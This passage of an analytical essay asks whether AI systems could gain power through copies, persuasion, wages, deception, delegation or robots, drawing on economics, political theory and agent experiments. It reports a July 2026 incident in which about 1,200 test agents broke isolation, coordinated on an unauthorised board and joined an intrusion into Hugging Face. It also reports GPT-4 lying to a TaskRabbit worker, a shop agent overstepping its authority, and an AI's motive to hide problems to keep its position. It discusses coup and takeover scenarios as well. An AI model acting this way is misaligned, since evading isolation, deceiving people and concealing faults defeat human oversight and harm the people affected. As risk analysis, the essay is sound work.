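Consent is harder still, because other people decide whether to give it. Grace notes that a person's power varies enormously with whether they are employed, listened to, paid, a citizen or the president. Patel similarly says that Trump's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Even complete knowledge of constitutional law would not give a model public office, and people may refuse to let AI systems own property, sign contracts or vote.

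An AI's lack of labour may be easier to fix than its lack of other people's consent. Developers can run as many copies of a trained model as their computers can handle, whereas nobody can make a hundred thousand copies of John von Neumann.

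## Could copies of an AI replace cooperation between people?

Several readers answered Patel by pointing out that an AI is easy to copy. They argued that a person with too much work has to find other people to help, while an AI could start a new instance of itself for each part of a project. It wouldn't have to recruit people or other AI systems, and it would prefer its own copies because they would share its goals.

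This copying argument assumes that copies can do the work of an organisation and would keep cooperating with one another, and either assumption could be false.

Patel himself expects a great deal from copies. In January 2025, more than a year before his essay on intelligence and power, he published *What fully automated firms will look like*, about companies in which AI systems do every job, including management. He thinks people pay too much attention to how intelligent each model will be and too little to what firms could do by copying it. He is writing about AI systems that can do nearly anything a person can, which today's cannot. He is only "25% sure" that his picture is roughly right.

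In the later essay, he presents automated firms as an alternative to a single AI that outthinks everybody. A company staffed by copies could sell better products at lower prices even if no copy were more persuasive than an ordinary salesperson. The two ideas may overlap, since a company that plans its products and supplies better than its rivals is, in a sense, outthinking them. But a firm that grows by selling things needs customers, suppliers and courts that enforce contracts, so it would still depend on people's consent.

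### What cooperation costs people

A firm that wants another engineer has to find one, judge their ability, and train them for months. After that, managers check the engineer's work, and colleagues spend part of each day telling one another what they are doing. The engineer may also care more about a promotion or a quiet life than about the firm's profits. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal, such as an owner, needs work from an agent who has different interests and often knows more about the job.

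The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because they reduce transaction costs. Renting an office and hiring all the staff again every morning, for example, would be very expensive. Patel infers that if AI makes coordination inside a firm much cheaper, firms will grow much larger.

Communication is the cost that grows most obviously with size. In a group of $n$ workers, each can talk to $n-1$ others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

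$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

There are 45 possible pairs in a group of ten workers and 499,500 in a group of 1,000. The second group has 100 times as many people but 11,100 times as many pairs. If every pair needed five minutes of conversation a week, each worker would spend 45 minutes a week talking in the group of ten and more than 83 hours in the group of 1,000.

Real firms avoid this by having managers. If each manager supervises ten people, 1,000 workers need 100 managers, who need ten managers of their own, who need one chief executive. The firm pays 111 extra salaries but has only 1,110 links between a person and their boss. It also loses information, because managers at each level pass on a summary of what they heard. Patel's example is Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who knows his company mostly through filtered reports, dashboards and key meetings.

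### Which of these costs do copies avoid?

A model's weights, the numbers that developers set during training, hold most of what it has learned. Copies have the same weights, so a firm could pay for training once and spread the cost over thousands of instances. It could therefore afford to give its models far more training than any human employee gets. Hiring would also become easier, because a firm that found one copy excellent at a job could start a thousand more with the same skills. Patel adds that firms could copy whole teams that had worked well together. Drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that successful companies don't reproduce themselves today because nobody can duplicate the people in them.

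Shared weights help less with communication. Two copies know the same chemistry, but if only one has read a contract, the other doesn't know what is in it. The copy that read it has to pass on either the whole contract, which takes the other copy time to process, or a summary, which leaves things out. The formula for the number of pairs in a group applies to copies as much as to people.

Patel expects future models to get around this by exchanging their internal representations directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He also imagines a central model that sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what they have learned. This would be a large advantage if it worked, but AI agents today mostly send one another text. According to a note in Patel's essay, having to compress a thought into a short message can turn a mass of information into an insight, which is a reason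 to keep something like text. He also relies on the idea that larger populations innovate faster, but the evidence for this from human societies is mixed.

A disadvantage of sharing weights is that copies tend to make the same mistakes, more than members of a human team do. Suppose three reviewers answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many reviewers vote. Real copies fall in between, because they can have different instructions and because models choose their words partly at random. But if every copy gets the same 5% of questions wrong, voting can't reduce the error rate below 5%.

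The number of copies also depends on how much computing power someone will provide. Patel predicts that computing power will become the main constraint, and that firms will spend the most on it where decisions matter most. He suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running an AI chief executive. An AI with no money and no permission to use a data centre can't decide to run itself at that scale. It may need fewer colleagues than a person does, but it still needs chips, and companies and governments own nearly all of them.

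### When a team of agents beats one agent

Researchers have begun to test how well AI agents work together. The broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. It compared a single agent with small teams whose members worked separately, debated as equals, reported to a coordinating agent, or both debated and reported to a coordinator. The table gives the single agent's success rate, averaged over the models, and how much better or worse the best and worst kinds of team did relative to it.

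| Task | Success of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

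Teams did well at financial analysis because the work splits easily into separate parts. One agent could study news about regulation, another could read company filings, a third could look at the effect on operations, and a coordinator could combine their findings. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used effort on messages between agents that a single agent could put into the task itself.

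Using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average across all the tasks and kinds of team. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time, presumably because there was less left to improve. This suggests that better models will need teams less for the tasks we give them now, though people will probably give them harder ones.

These results are weaker evidence against the copying argument than they may appear. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total number of reasoning steps. This is the right way to compare designs, but it tests whether to divide a fixed number of steps among several agents, while the copying argument is about an AI that gets more done by running more copies on more computers. The teams were also small, with at most four agents in the statistical analysis, and the two software-related tests used only 20 problems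 for each combination of model and team.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing pure copies. In each team, one to eight agents ran on the same model, with different assigned personalities and expertise, and took turns discussing a question for three rounds. Teams of small models generally did no better than one agent. With larger models, performance tended to rise as agents joined, then fall. In one test on abstract algebra, accuracy was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

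The amount of text the agents read rose with roughly the square of their number. In the opening round, the second speaker reads one earlier contribution, the third reads two, and so on. For $n$ agents this adds up to $n(n-1)/2$, the number of pairs in the group, or 28 for a group of eight. To test whether the agents were just struggling with long conversations, Li and colleagues padded all the conversations to the same length with meaningless text. Accuracy still rose and then fell as the group grew, which points to a problem with the discussion itself. But each accuracy figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, and the fall between four and eight agents amounts to four answers out of 51, so the exact size at which copies stop helping is unknown.

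*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger set of debates. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in subjects such as medicine, finance and coding, and analysed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they were more likely to suppress a correct answer that only a minority supported. Letting agents look up evidence helped far more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

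Teams built from a single model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but they failed to recover from errors more often. We would expect this if copies understand one another easily and share blind spots. Nearly all the debates contained mistakes, including 91% of a sample of debates that reached the right answer. Successful teams differed mainly in recovering from their mistakes more often. A wrong way of framing the question persisted in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones.

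*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar failures in forecasting. In one case, agents abandoned a correct minority view because other agents criticized it. In another, agents later in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence. Both failures are also common in human committees.

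Earlier research by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, attributed much of the trouble to how the agents were organised. They collected 1,642 records from seven systems, which failed between 41% and 87% of the time. In one system, an agent that knew how a phone app expected usernames to look didn't tell its supervisor, the supervisor didn't ask, and they kept trying to log in. In another, which imitates a software company, the agent playing the product chief could end a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. With the same model, giving the chief executive the last word improved success by 9.4%, and adding a check of whether the program met its overall purpose improved it by 15.6%.

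Most of those systems used models that are now old, so their failure rates are little evidence about systems in 2026. The finding about organisation may last longer. Cemri and colleagues point out that organisations of sophisticated people can fail catastrophically if they are badly structured, and there is no obvious reason why organisations of copies would be exempt. But once somebody found a structure that worked, an AI firm could copy it exactly, which is notoriously difficult with a human office.

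A single agent can also do some tasks that seem to call for several specialists. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of written skills can come close to the performance of a team of agents while processing much less text. This works until the library holds too many skills that are easy to confuse. The remaining reason to run copies is to get through a large amount of work, and small laboratory tasks are a poor test of that.

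### Half a million lines of code

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, offers a better test. In a case reported in July 2026, AI agents took 11 days to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of code in another programming language. One engineer supervised the project, which used about 50 automated workflows.

That is an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day. Reading them at one line per second would take thirteen and a half hours, so one person could not have reviewed them all carefully. The engineer would have had to rely on automatic checks and on agents that reviewed other agents' work. For this project, copies seem to have replaced most of the labour and most of the meetings of a human team.

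However, a port is unusually well suited to copies. The old program defines what the new one should do, so nobody has to decide what to build. Agents can work on different files at the same time and test whether each piece behaves like the original. A port resembles the financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' study more than the Minecraft planning, and it requires little of the judgment that Kirgis and colleagues found missing when agents attempted original research. An AI that wanted to acquire power would face some jobs like this one and many others with no finished example to check the pieces against.

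### Do copies share goals?

An AI instance's aims depend on its instructions and situation as well as its weights, so we can't assume, as the copying argument does, that copies would be loyal to one another. A company could use one copy of a model to negotiate for a buyer and another to negotiate for the seller, and the two would have opposite aims despite their identical weights.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about advanced AI, argues in *Why intelligence isn't a thing* that intelligence is a resource, not an entity. Developers can run millions of copies of a model for many different purposes, and he sees these copies as a pool of resources with no single will. If he is right, it is a mistake for the copying argument to treat them as one AI, because a million instances that serve a million customers have no common project. But Drexler accepts that people could build powerful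 agents, and thousands of instances could still share one aim if somebody gives it to them or if training happens to produce it.

Copies with no assigned tasks could also come into conflict if their goals refer to themselves. If training gives a model the goal that as many paperclips as possible should exist, every copy has the same goal, and it doesn't matter to any of them which copy makes the paperclips. But if the goal is "I should keep running", "I" refers to a different copy in each case, so the copies are rivals if a server has room for only one of them. Making them more alike would not help, just as identical twins who both want to win a race can't both win.

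So loyalty among copies is most likely when their goals are about the world rather than themselves and their tasks don't set them against each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns about the opposite case, in which agents "fail competently". Each agent pursues its own goal skilfully and strategically, and together they produce a result that nobody wanted. Most failures in the experiments above came from incompetence, so they are weak evidence of how more capable agents with conflicting goals would behave.

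### Would an AI trust its successors?

The economist Joshua Gans turns the doubt about loyalty into a reason for reassurance. In Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips shares the world with people of different strengths. Anyone can seize all the resources of anyone weaker. The AI can become stronger, but only by spending resources, so it chooses a strength $y$ to solve

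$$\max_{y}\; \pi_A\!\left(\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)\right)$$

where

- $f(s)$ is the amount of resources held by people of strength $s$, so the integral is everything the AI can seize from people weaker than itself;
- $c(y)$ is what it costs the AI to reach strength $y$;
- $\pi_A$ is the number of paperclips it can make from what is left.

An AI gains by becoming slightly stronger whenever the next strongest person has more resources than the extra resources needed to overpower them. If this holds for every person up to the strongest, the AI takes everyone's resources.

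Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. To become powerful, the paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on an AI that cares about power and not about paperclips. This successor would soon become the stronger of the two and take its creator's resources. The paperclip AI would foresee that no paperclips would get made, so it would leave the successor switched off. It could safely create research specialists, which can't seize anything, but it would have to get its resources by trading with people.

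People worry about losing control of AI, and Gans points out that an AI would face the same risk with any more powerful AI it created. The argument is persuasive when a system has to train a successor with new weights, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee what goals the successor would have.

Gans's argument is much weaker when an AI makes plain copies of itself. A copy of the paperclip AI has the same goal, so it poses little threat to the original. Gans rules this case out by assuming that only specialists with different goals can improve an AI's abilities. That assumption is doubtful because developers now routinely use one model for many different jobs without retraining it. Gans says the danger to people returns if an AI can gain new abilities while keeping its original goal, and he doesn't claim to know whether it can.

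The argument also holds only if the AI is more cautious than its makers. In the model, people face the same control problem with the paperclip AI and switch it on anyway. An AI might make the same choice if it were racing rivals or overestimated its control over its successors.

If copies did share goals, human owners might have more to worry about. Patel expects the principal-agent problem to disappear among the copies that run a firm, but to get worse between those copies and the shareholders, who would know roughly as little as they do now. Human employees who learn that their boss is planning something illegal can refuse, resign or call a journalist, but copies that all agreed with the plan would do none of these things.

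### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how a large group of AI agents behaves when its developer doesn't intend it to cooperate. OpenAI was testing its agents' computer security skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

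With 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs, too many for every agent to keep in touch with every other. With a shared board, each agent only has to read and write in one place. People use noticeboards and group chats for the same reason, so this coordination was not superhuman. But hundreds of people who had never met would normally need some time, and probably a leader or wages, before they joined a project like this.

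The numbers also suggest that the 1,200 agents were less unified than a single agent but more coordinated than unrelated individuals. Around 500 did not join, and we can't tell from the count alone whether they had different aims, had other work to do or never saw the relevant messages. According to METR, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. If so, they may have cooperated because they were in the same test and wanted the same information for similar reasons. Copies with less in common might not have worked together at all, and an AI that wanted thousands of reliable helpers would have to give them a shared task as well as shared weights.

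## Could an AI get people to act for it?

An AI can get more labour by running more copies of itself, but the copies can't command a regiment, grant a planning permit or vote. Those powers belong to people, who have them only because other people accept that they do. The end of an American presidency illustrates Patel's point that power comes mostly from authority and trust. A president loses command of the armed forces at noon on the last day of their term, although they are just as intelligent as they were a minute earlier.

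An AI that wanted power would therefore have to get people to act for it, or else make those people unnecessary.

### Why rulers need their guards

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume was surprised at how easily a few people govern many. The governed are always physically stronger, so he concluded that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion." By this he meant beliefs such as the belief that the government is useful or that the ruler has a right to rule. Even rule by terror depends on opinion. Hume wrote that a Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals, but he had to win over the guards who forced them to obey. In 193 AD, the guards murdered the emperor and auctioned the throne.

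Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built a mathematical theory on a similar idea in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Every leader has a winning coalition, which is the group whose support they need to stay in office. A dictator's might consist of generals, police chiefs and party bosses. The members come from a larger selectorate, meaning everyone who could in principle become one of those supporters. A supporter who considers joining a rival takes a risk, because the rival may win and then choose other people. Leaving aside anything the rival pays in advance, a supporter who cares only about money stays loyal as long as

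$$g \ge \frac{W}{S}\, g'$$

where

- $g$ is what the current leader pays each supporter a year;
- $g'$ is what the rival would pay each supporter a year after winning;
- $W$ is the size of the winning coalition and $S$ the size of the selectorate, so $W/S$ is the chance of getting a lasting place in the rival's coalition if the rival picks at random.

Suppose a dictator needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of a million. A supporter who defects to a rival has a one in 1,000 chance of a place in the rival's coalition, so the rival would have to offer more than 1,000 times the current pay. In an election where a leader needs half the voters, the chance is one in two, and a rival only has to offer a little more than double. The theory predicts that a dictator's inner circle will stay loyal as long as the dictator can keep paying them. Political scientists dispute how well the evidence supports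 the theory, partly because countries with large coalitions tend to be democratic in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of coalition size.

The formula has no term for the leader's intelligence. The sceptical LessWrong contributor gives an example that fits it well. A Russian with an IQ of 220 works out how to get energy from cold fusion (nuclear fusion at around room temperature, which nobody has achieved) and offers the plans to Putin out of patriotism. The contributor expects the inventor to be shot and the plans suppressed, because Russia's economy and the power of Putin's wealthy supporters depend on energy exports. The invention might help most Russians, but it would hurt the people who keep Putin in office.

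The inventor also chose an unlikely buyer. China's leaders might have paid a lot for the same plans, because China imports a great deal of oil and gas. The example therefore shows that an inventor with no organisation needs a powerful person who would gain from the invention, not that discoveries bring no power. An AI that couldn't build what it designed would need such a person too.

The contributor also imagines trying to become the dictator of a rich country. Charisma, ruthlessness, the right former classmates and an economic depression would all help. The contributor guesses that an IQ of about 120 would be enough to avoid blunders.

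### Do people follow the cleverest leader?

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017) arrived at the same number by measuring something different. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton studied 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About eight people, including subordinates, colleagues and the boss, anonymously rated each manager on behaviour that people associate with good leaders, such as inspiring others, setting a strategy and helping staff reach their goals. Some of the managers also took a 12-minute intelligence test.

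Ratings rose steeply with intelligence among managers near the average, levelled off at an IQ of about 120, and were falling by 128. This pattern appeared on eight of the ten scales for good leadership, after adjustments for personality, age, gender, company, country and year.

Simonton had predicted such a curve in 1985. He assumed that a leader gains influence over people who are less intelligent but close enough to follow what the leader says, and loses influence because of people who are more intelligent and can criticize. Suppose that intelligence in the group follows a bell curve, and that the leader is $z$ standard deviations above the group's average. The leader's influence is then

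$$L(z) = \big[\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-c)\big] - \big[1 - \Phi(z)\big]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the group who score below $z$, and $c$ is how far below the leader a person can be and still follow. The first bracket is the share of people who understand the leader, and the second is the share who can criticize. Influence is greatest at

$$z^* = \frac{c}{2} + \frac{\ln 2}{c}$$

Simonton set $c$ at one standard deviation, which puts the peak about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. Antonakis and colleagues estimated that the managers' staff had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected a peak at 124. They found it at 120, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

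The formula also suggests how an AI might avoid the problem. If people could follow a leader three standard deviations above them, the peak would move up to 1.7, and with a limit of ten standard deviations it would move to 5.1. Antonakis and colleagues accept that comprehension would stop mattering if leaders could simplify their message and everyone accepted the simple version. They assume human leaders generally can't do this, because the simple version sounds condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. An AI could talk to each person separately, giving an engineer the equations and a sales director a two-sentence summary.

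But removing the limit on comprehension wouldn't give an AI unlimited influence. Without that limit, a leader two standard deviations more intelligent than average has 95% of the highest possible influence, since hardly anyone in the group is more intelligent, and a leader ten standard deviations above average has nearly 100%. In this model, a superintelligence would have only slightly more influence over a group than the group's cleverest member has. Very intelligent leaders may also seem too cerebral to be "one of us", which an AI can't fix by using simpler language.

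The study's evidence is limited. Only 171 of the managers had complete data, and if their scores followed a bell curve, only about ten had an IQ above 128. The ratings also measured how people perceived the managers, not what the managers achieved. Antonakis and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.55 between the estimated intelligence of US presidents and historians' ratings of their performance. People may prefer a leader they can understand and still be better off with a cleverer one. That wouldn't help an AI get chosen as a leader, but it could help one that already had the job.

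### Persuasion

Persuasion is the most obvious way for an AI without any authority to get help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this so far. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for the policy, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were writing to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

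The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. For example, the elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
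|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching narrowed the gap only slightly, even though it let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

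The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from producing more material, which takes speed but not necessarily greater cunning or deeper thought. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and it hardly mattered whether the claims were true.

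In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. One group first talked to an AI, and another to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These effects were large for short conversations, but they faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

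A person who gives 20 pence of an unexpected pound, or moves 13 points towards a policy, has risked nothing. The guards in Hume's example have to keep obeying when obeying is dangerous, when a rival offers them money, and when their families think they are on the wrong side. No experiment has tested whether an AI can create that kind of loyalty. The participants had also agreed to talk for pay, and most people who receive a political message from a stranger don't spend 14 minutes discussing it.

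An AI can, however, talk to many people individually and repeatedly, and a single conversation can't show the effect of that. A reader of Patel's essay imagines an election where only one candidate can talk to every voter individually. If 1.9 points remain after one conversation, a monthly conversation might maintain a larger effect, or people might get bored and stop replying. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question. They also note that influence could go to whoever controls the AI systems and decides which positions they argue for.

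### Wages

Most people who help an organisation have never been persuaded of its goals. A courier delivers parcels for money and doesn't ask about the customer's plans. An AI with money could therefore get a lot of labour from people who feel no loyalty to it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes an early case. In a safety test, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. A researcher helped it use TaskRabbit, a website where people sell small services, and it asked a worker there to solve the puzzle. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

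The AI in a later experiment was less successful at hiring. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claudius, a version of the company's model Claude, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius asked them to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when another employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

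The lack of authority was a much bigger problem than the wage. An employer needs a way to pay and usually a legal identity, and someone has to provide both. Claudius couldn't pay its suppliers, because Anthropic had withheld a payment tool so that a person would check each purchase. An AI might get around such restrictions by stealing money or finding a person willing to act as its front. But a wage buys help only until somebody offers more or the worker learns something that makes the job seem not worth it.

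### Can an AI run a business?

Running a shop requires a mix of skills that persuasion experiments don't test. Claudius had to find suppliers, set prices, deal with customers and say no to some of them. It lost money in the first phase, which lasted about a month in 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

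Anthropic reported in December 2025 on a second phase with newer models and better tools, including records of customers and item costs. The business expanded to New York and London, and it had far fewer weeks that lost money. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either.

Claudius also got an AI manager, a "chief executive" named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

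Staff easily manipulated both of them. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius believed this and, after some further confusion, announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The project's organisers had to reinstate Cash.

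Adam Elkus predicted this kind of trouble in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He argues that other people are the greatest obstacle to any plan, yet in stories of AI takeover the machine gets people to do whatever it wants and only the humans run into difficulties. Putin had an entire state to work with when he invaded Ukraine, but his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear. People also learn to cheat machines that manage them. Elkus mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded to trigger higher prices from the companies' software.

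The models in *Project Vend* are now old, and Anthropic blames many of their mistakes on training to be helpful, which made them behave more like friends than traders. A developer could train an AI to be tougher. So the shop is decent evidence that a 2025 AI was a gullible manager, but weak evidence about later ones.

### Deception

An AI could also get help by lying about who it is or what the help is for, as GPT-4 did on TaskRabbit. People don't always agree to such requests. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a software maintainer refused an AI agent's request.

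Deception becomes harder as a plan involves more people. Suppose each helper has a 1% chance of noticing something wrong and raising the alarm, independently of the others. A plan that needs 100 helpers then has a 37% chance of staying secret, and one that needs 500 has less than a 1% chance. An AI could lower the risk by splitting the work into pieces that each look innocent. This works better for ordering laboratory equipment than for overthrowing a government, because soldiers surrounding a parliament can see that they are acting against the government.

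A reader replying to the LessWrong contributor describes how an AI might combine all of these methods. It would make money, start companies, win people over with clever marketing, fund a political party and put a figurehead in office. Richard Hanania doubts such plans in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, where he calls himself a complete novice on AI. He argues that each step is harder than the last, so an AI that can manipulate a few engineers may still be unable to take over a state. A slow plan also gives people time to respond, perhaps with other AI systems.

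This objection is good when an AI has to win power from people who resist it, but less convincing when people hand over power voluntarily, because then nobody is trying to counter the AI.

### When people hand over decisions

In December 2025 Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let AI agents trade on behalf of 69 employees. Each employee told an agent what they wanted to sell or buy and got a budget of $100. The agents bargained with one another for a week, with no person approving any deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One employee got a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Almost half of the participants said they would pay for such a service.

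The employees gave the agents this authority for convenience, so the agents didn't have to persuade or deceive anyone to get it. In parallel runs that didn't count, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, on items with a median price of $12. But participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice they had done worse.

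Agents that trade snowboards have very little power. Companies would give AI systems much more by letting them choose suppliers, approve loans or dismiss staff, as would governments by letting them make decisions about benefits, policing or targets in a war. A person would still have the formal authority, but if that person approves whatever the AI recommends, because checking takes too long or the recommendations are usually good, the AI makes the decisions in practice.

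Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the most extreme form of delegation in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Even dictators now need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people sometimes refuse. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might seize power without many people's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this could happen even in an established democracy.

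One worry is that AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. Another is that a developer could build in a secret loyalty that others fail to detect. A third is that a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems. The argument holds only if AI systems become much better than today's and surpass top experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Replacing soldiers would also require robots or other machines that can hold a street.

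Suppose AI replaces 900 of the dictator's 1,000 essential supporters. By the selectorate formula, a supporter who defects to a rival with the same technology then has a one in 10,000 chance of a place in the rival's coalition, instead of one in 1,000. The dictator can also pay each of the remaining 100 supporters ten times as much from the same budget. They would have less reason to rebel, and the 900 who were replaced could no longer threaten to stop working.

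At first this gives more power to a person, not to an AI. But the ruler's guards would now be AI systems. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI, and can't easily use people to control it. If every guard were a copy of one model, they might all refuse an order together, or all obey somebody else. Human guards rarely agree so completely, which makes them less obedient but also less able to replace the ruler.

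Whether this makes an AI powerful depends on its goals. An AI army that reliably obeyed its commander would make the commander very powerful but have no power of its own. If its goals differed from the commander's, it could use the authority it had already been given to take over.

### Can people take the authority back?

Many people would reply that people can take back whatever they hand over to an AI. A company can cancel an agent's account, and a government can dismiss an automated official more easily than a human one, who might sue. In *Project Vend*, for example, when Claudius appointed the wrong chief executive, its overseers reversed the decision, and Claudius could not stop them.

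That worked because the mistake was obvious and nobody depended on the shop. Either could be false in other cases. The participants in *Project Deal* who had a worse agent didn't know it, and people don't withdraw authority over a problem they haven't noticed. An AI that wanted to keep its position would also have a reason to hide problems.

Dependence is harder to fix than ignorance, because a firm can know that an AI system is risky and still keep using it. Suppose a firm earns an extra $1 million a month from an AI system and thinks there is a 1% chance each month that the system will cost it $50 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a month, which is less than the gain, so the firm keeps the system running. It would make the same choice if the accident would also do $500 million of damage to other people, unless a court or regulator made it pay for that damage. A firm that has dismissed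 the staff who used to do the work also can't easily switch the system off. If its competitors keep their AI systems, it may go out of business before it can rehire those staff.

Hume's subjects also had the power to stop obeying, and most never used it. Anyone who considered disobeying had to ask whether others would do the same, because a lone rebel goes to prison. People who would prefer to shut down a harmful AI system could be in the same position, with each firm or country waiting for the others to go first.

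The AI would also have defenders. In selectorate theory, a leader stays in power by rewarding the people whose support is essential. An AI that made a thousand influential people rich would similarly give them a reason to keep it switched on, even if they didn't trust or like it, as long as they expected to be poorer without it.

Revoking an AI's authority is most reliable when people can see what the AI is doing, can manage without it, and still control the electricity and computers it runs on. It is least reliable with an automated army, because someone would have to enforce the order to disarm.

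## Could an AI act through tools and robots without human help?

The robots in an automated army can't go on strike, but their batteries run down and their joints wear out. If people make the spare parts, they keep some power over the robots. Whether robots would free an AI from relying on people therefore depends on who builds and maintains them.

An AI could have any of three levels of independence.

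| Level | Example | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Work wholly in software | Rewriting a program, breaking into a company's network | Electricity, chips, repairs to the data centre, all physical work |
| Physical work by machines that people maintain | Driverless taxis, robot arms in a car factory | Spare parts, repairs, new machines, the jobs that machines can't do |
| Self-sufficient AI | None exists | Nothing |

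Even an AI that works only in software can move objects, because people have connected so many machines and workers to computers. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI imagines an AI that takes over an Amazon warehouse. It could send any product to any address without the staff noticing, since they already follow the system's packing instructions. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes the newsletter, replied that he had trouble seeing how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones would lead to taking over the world.

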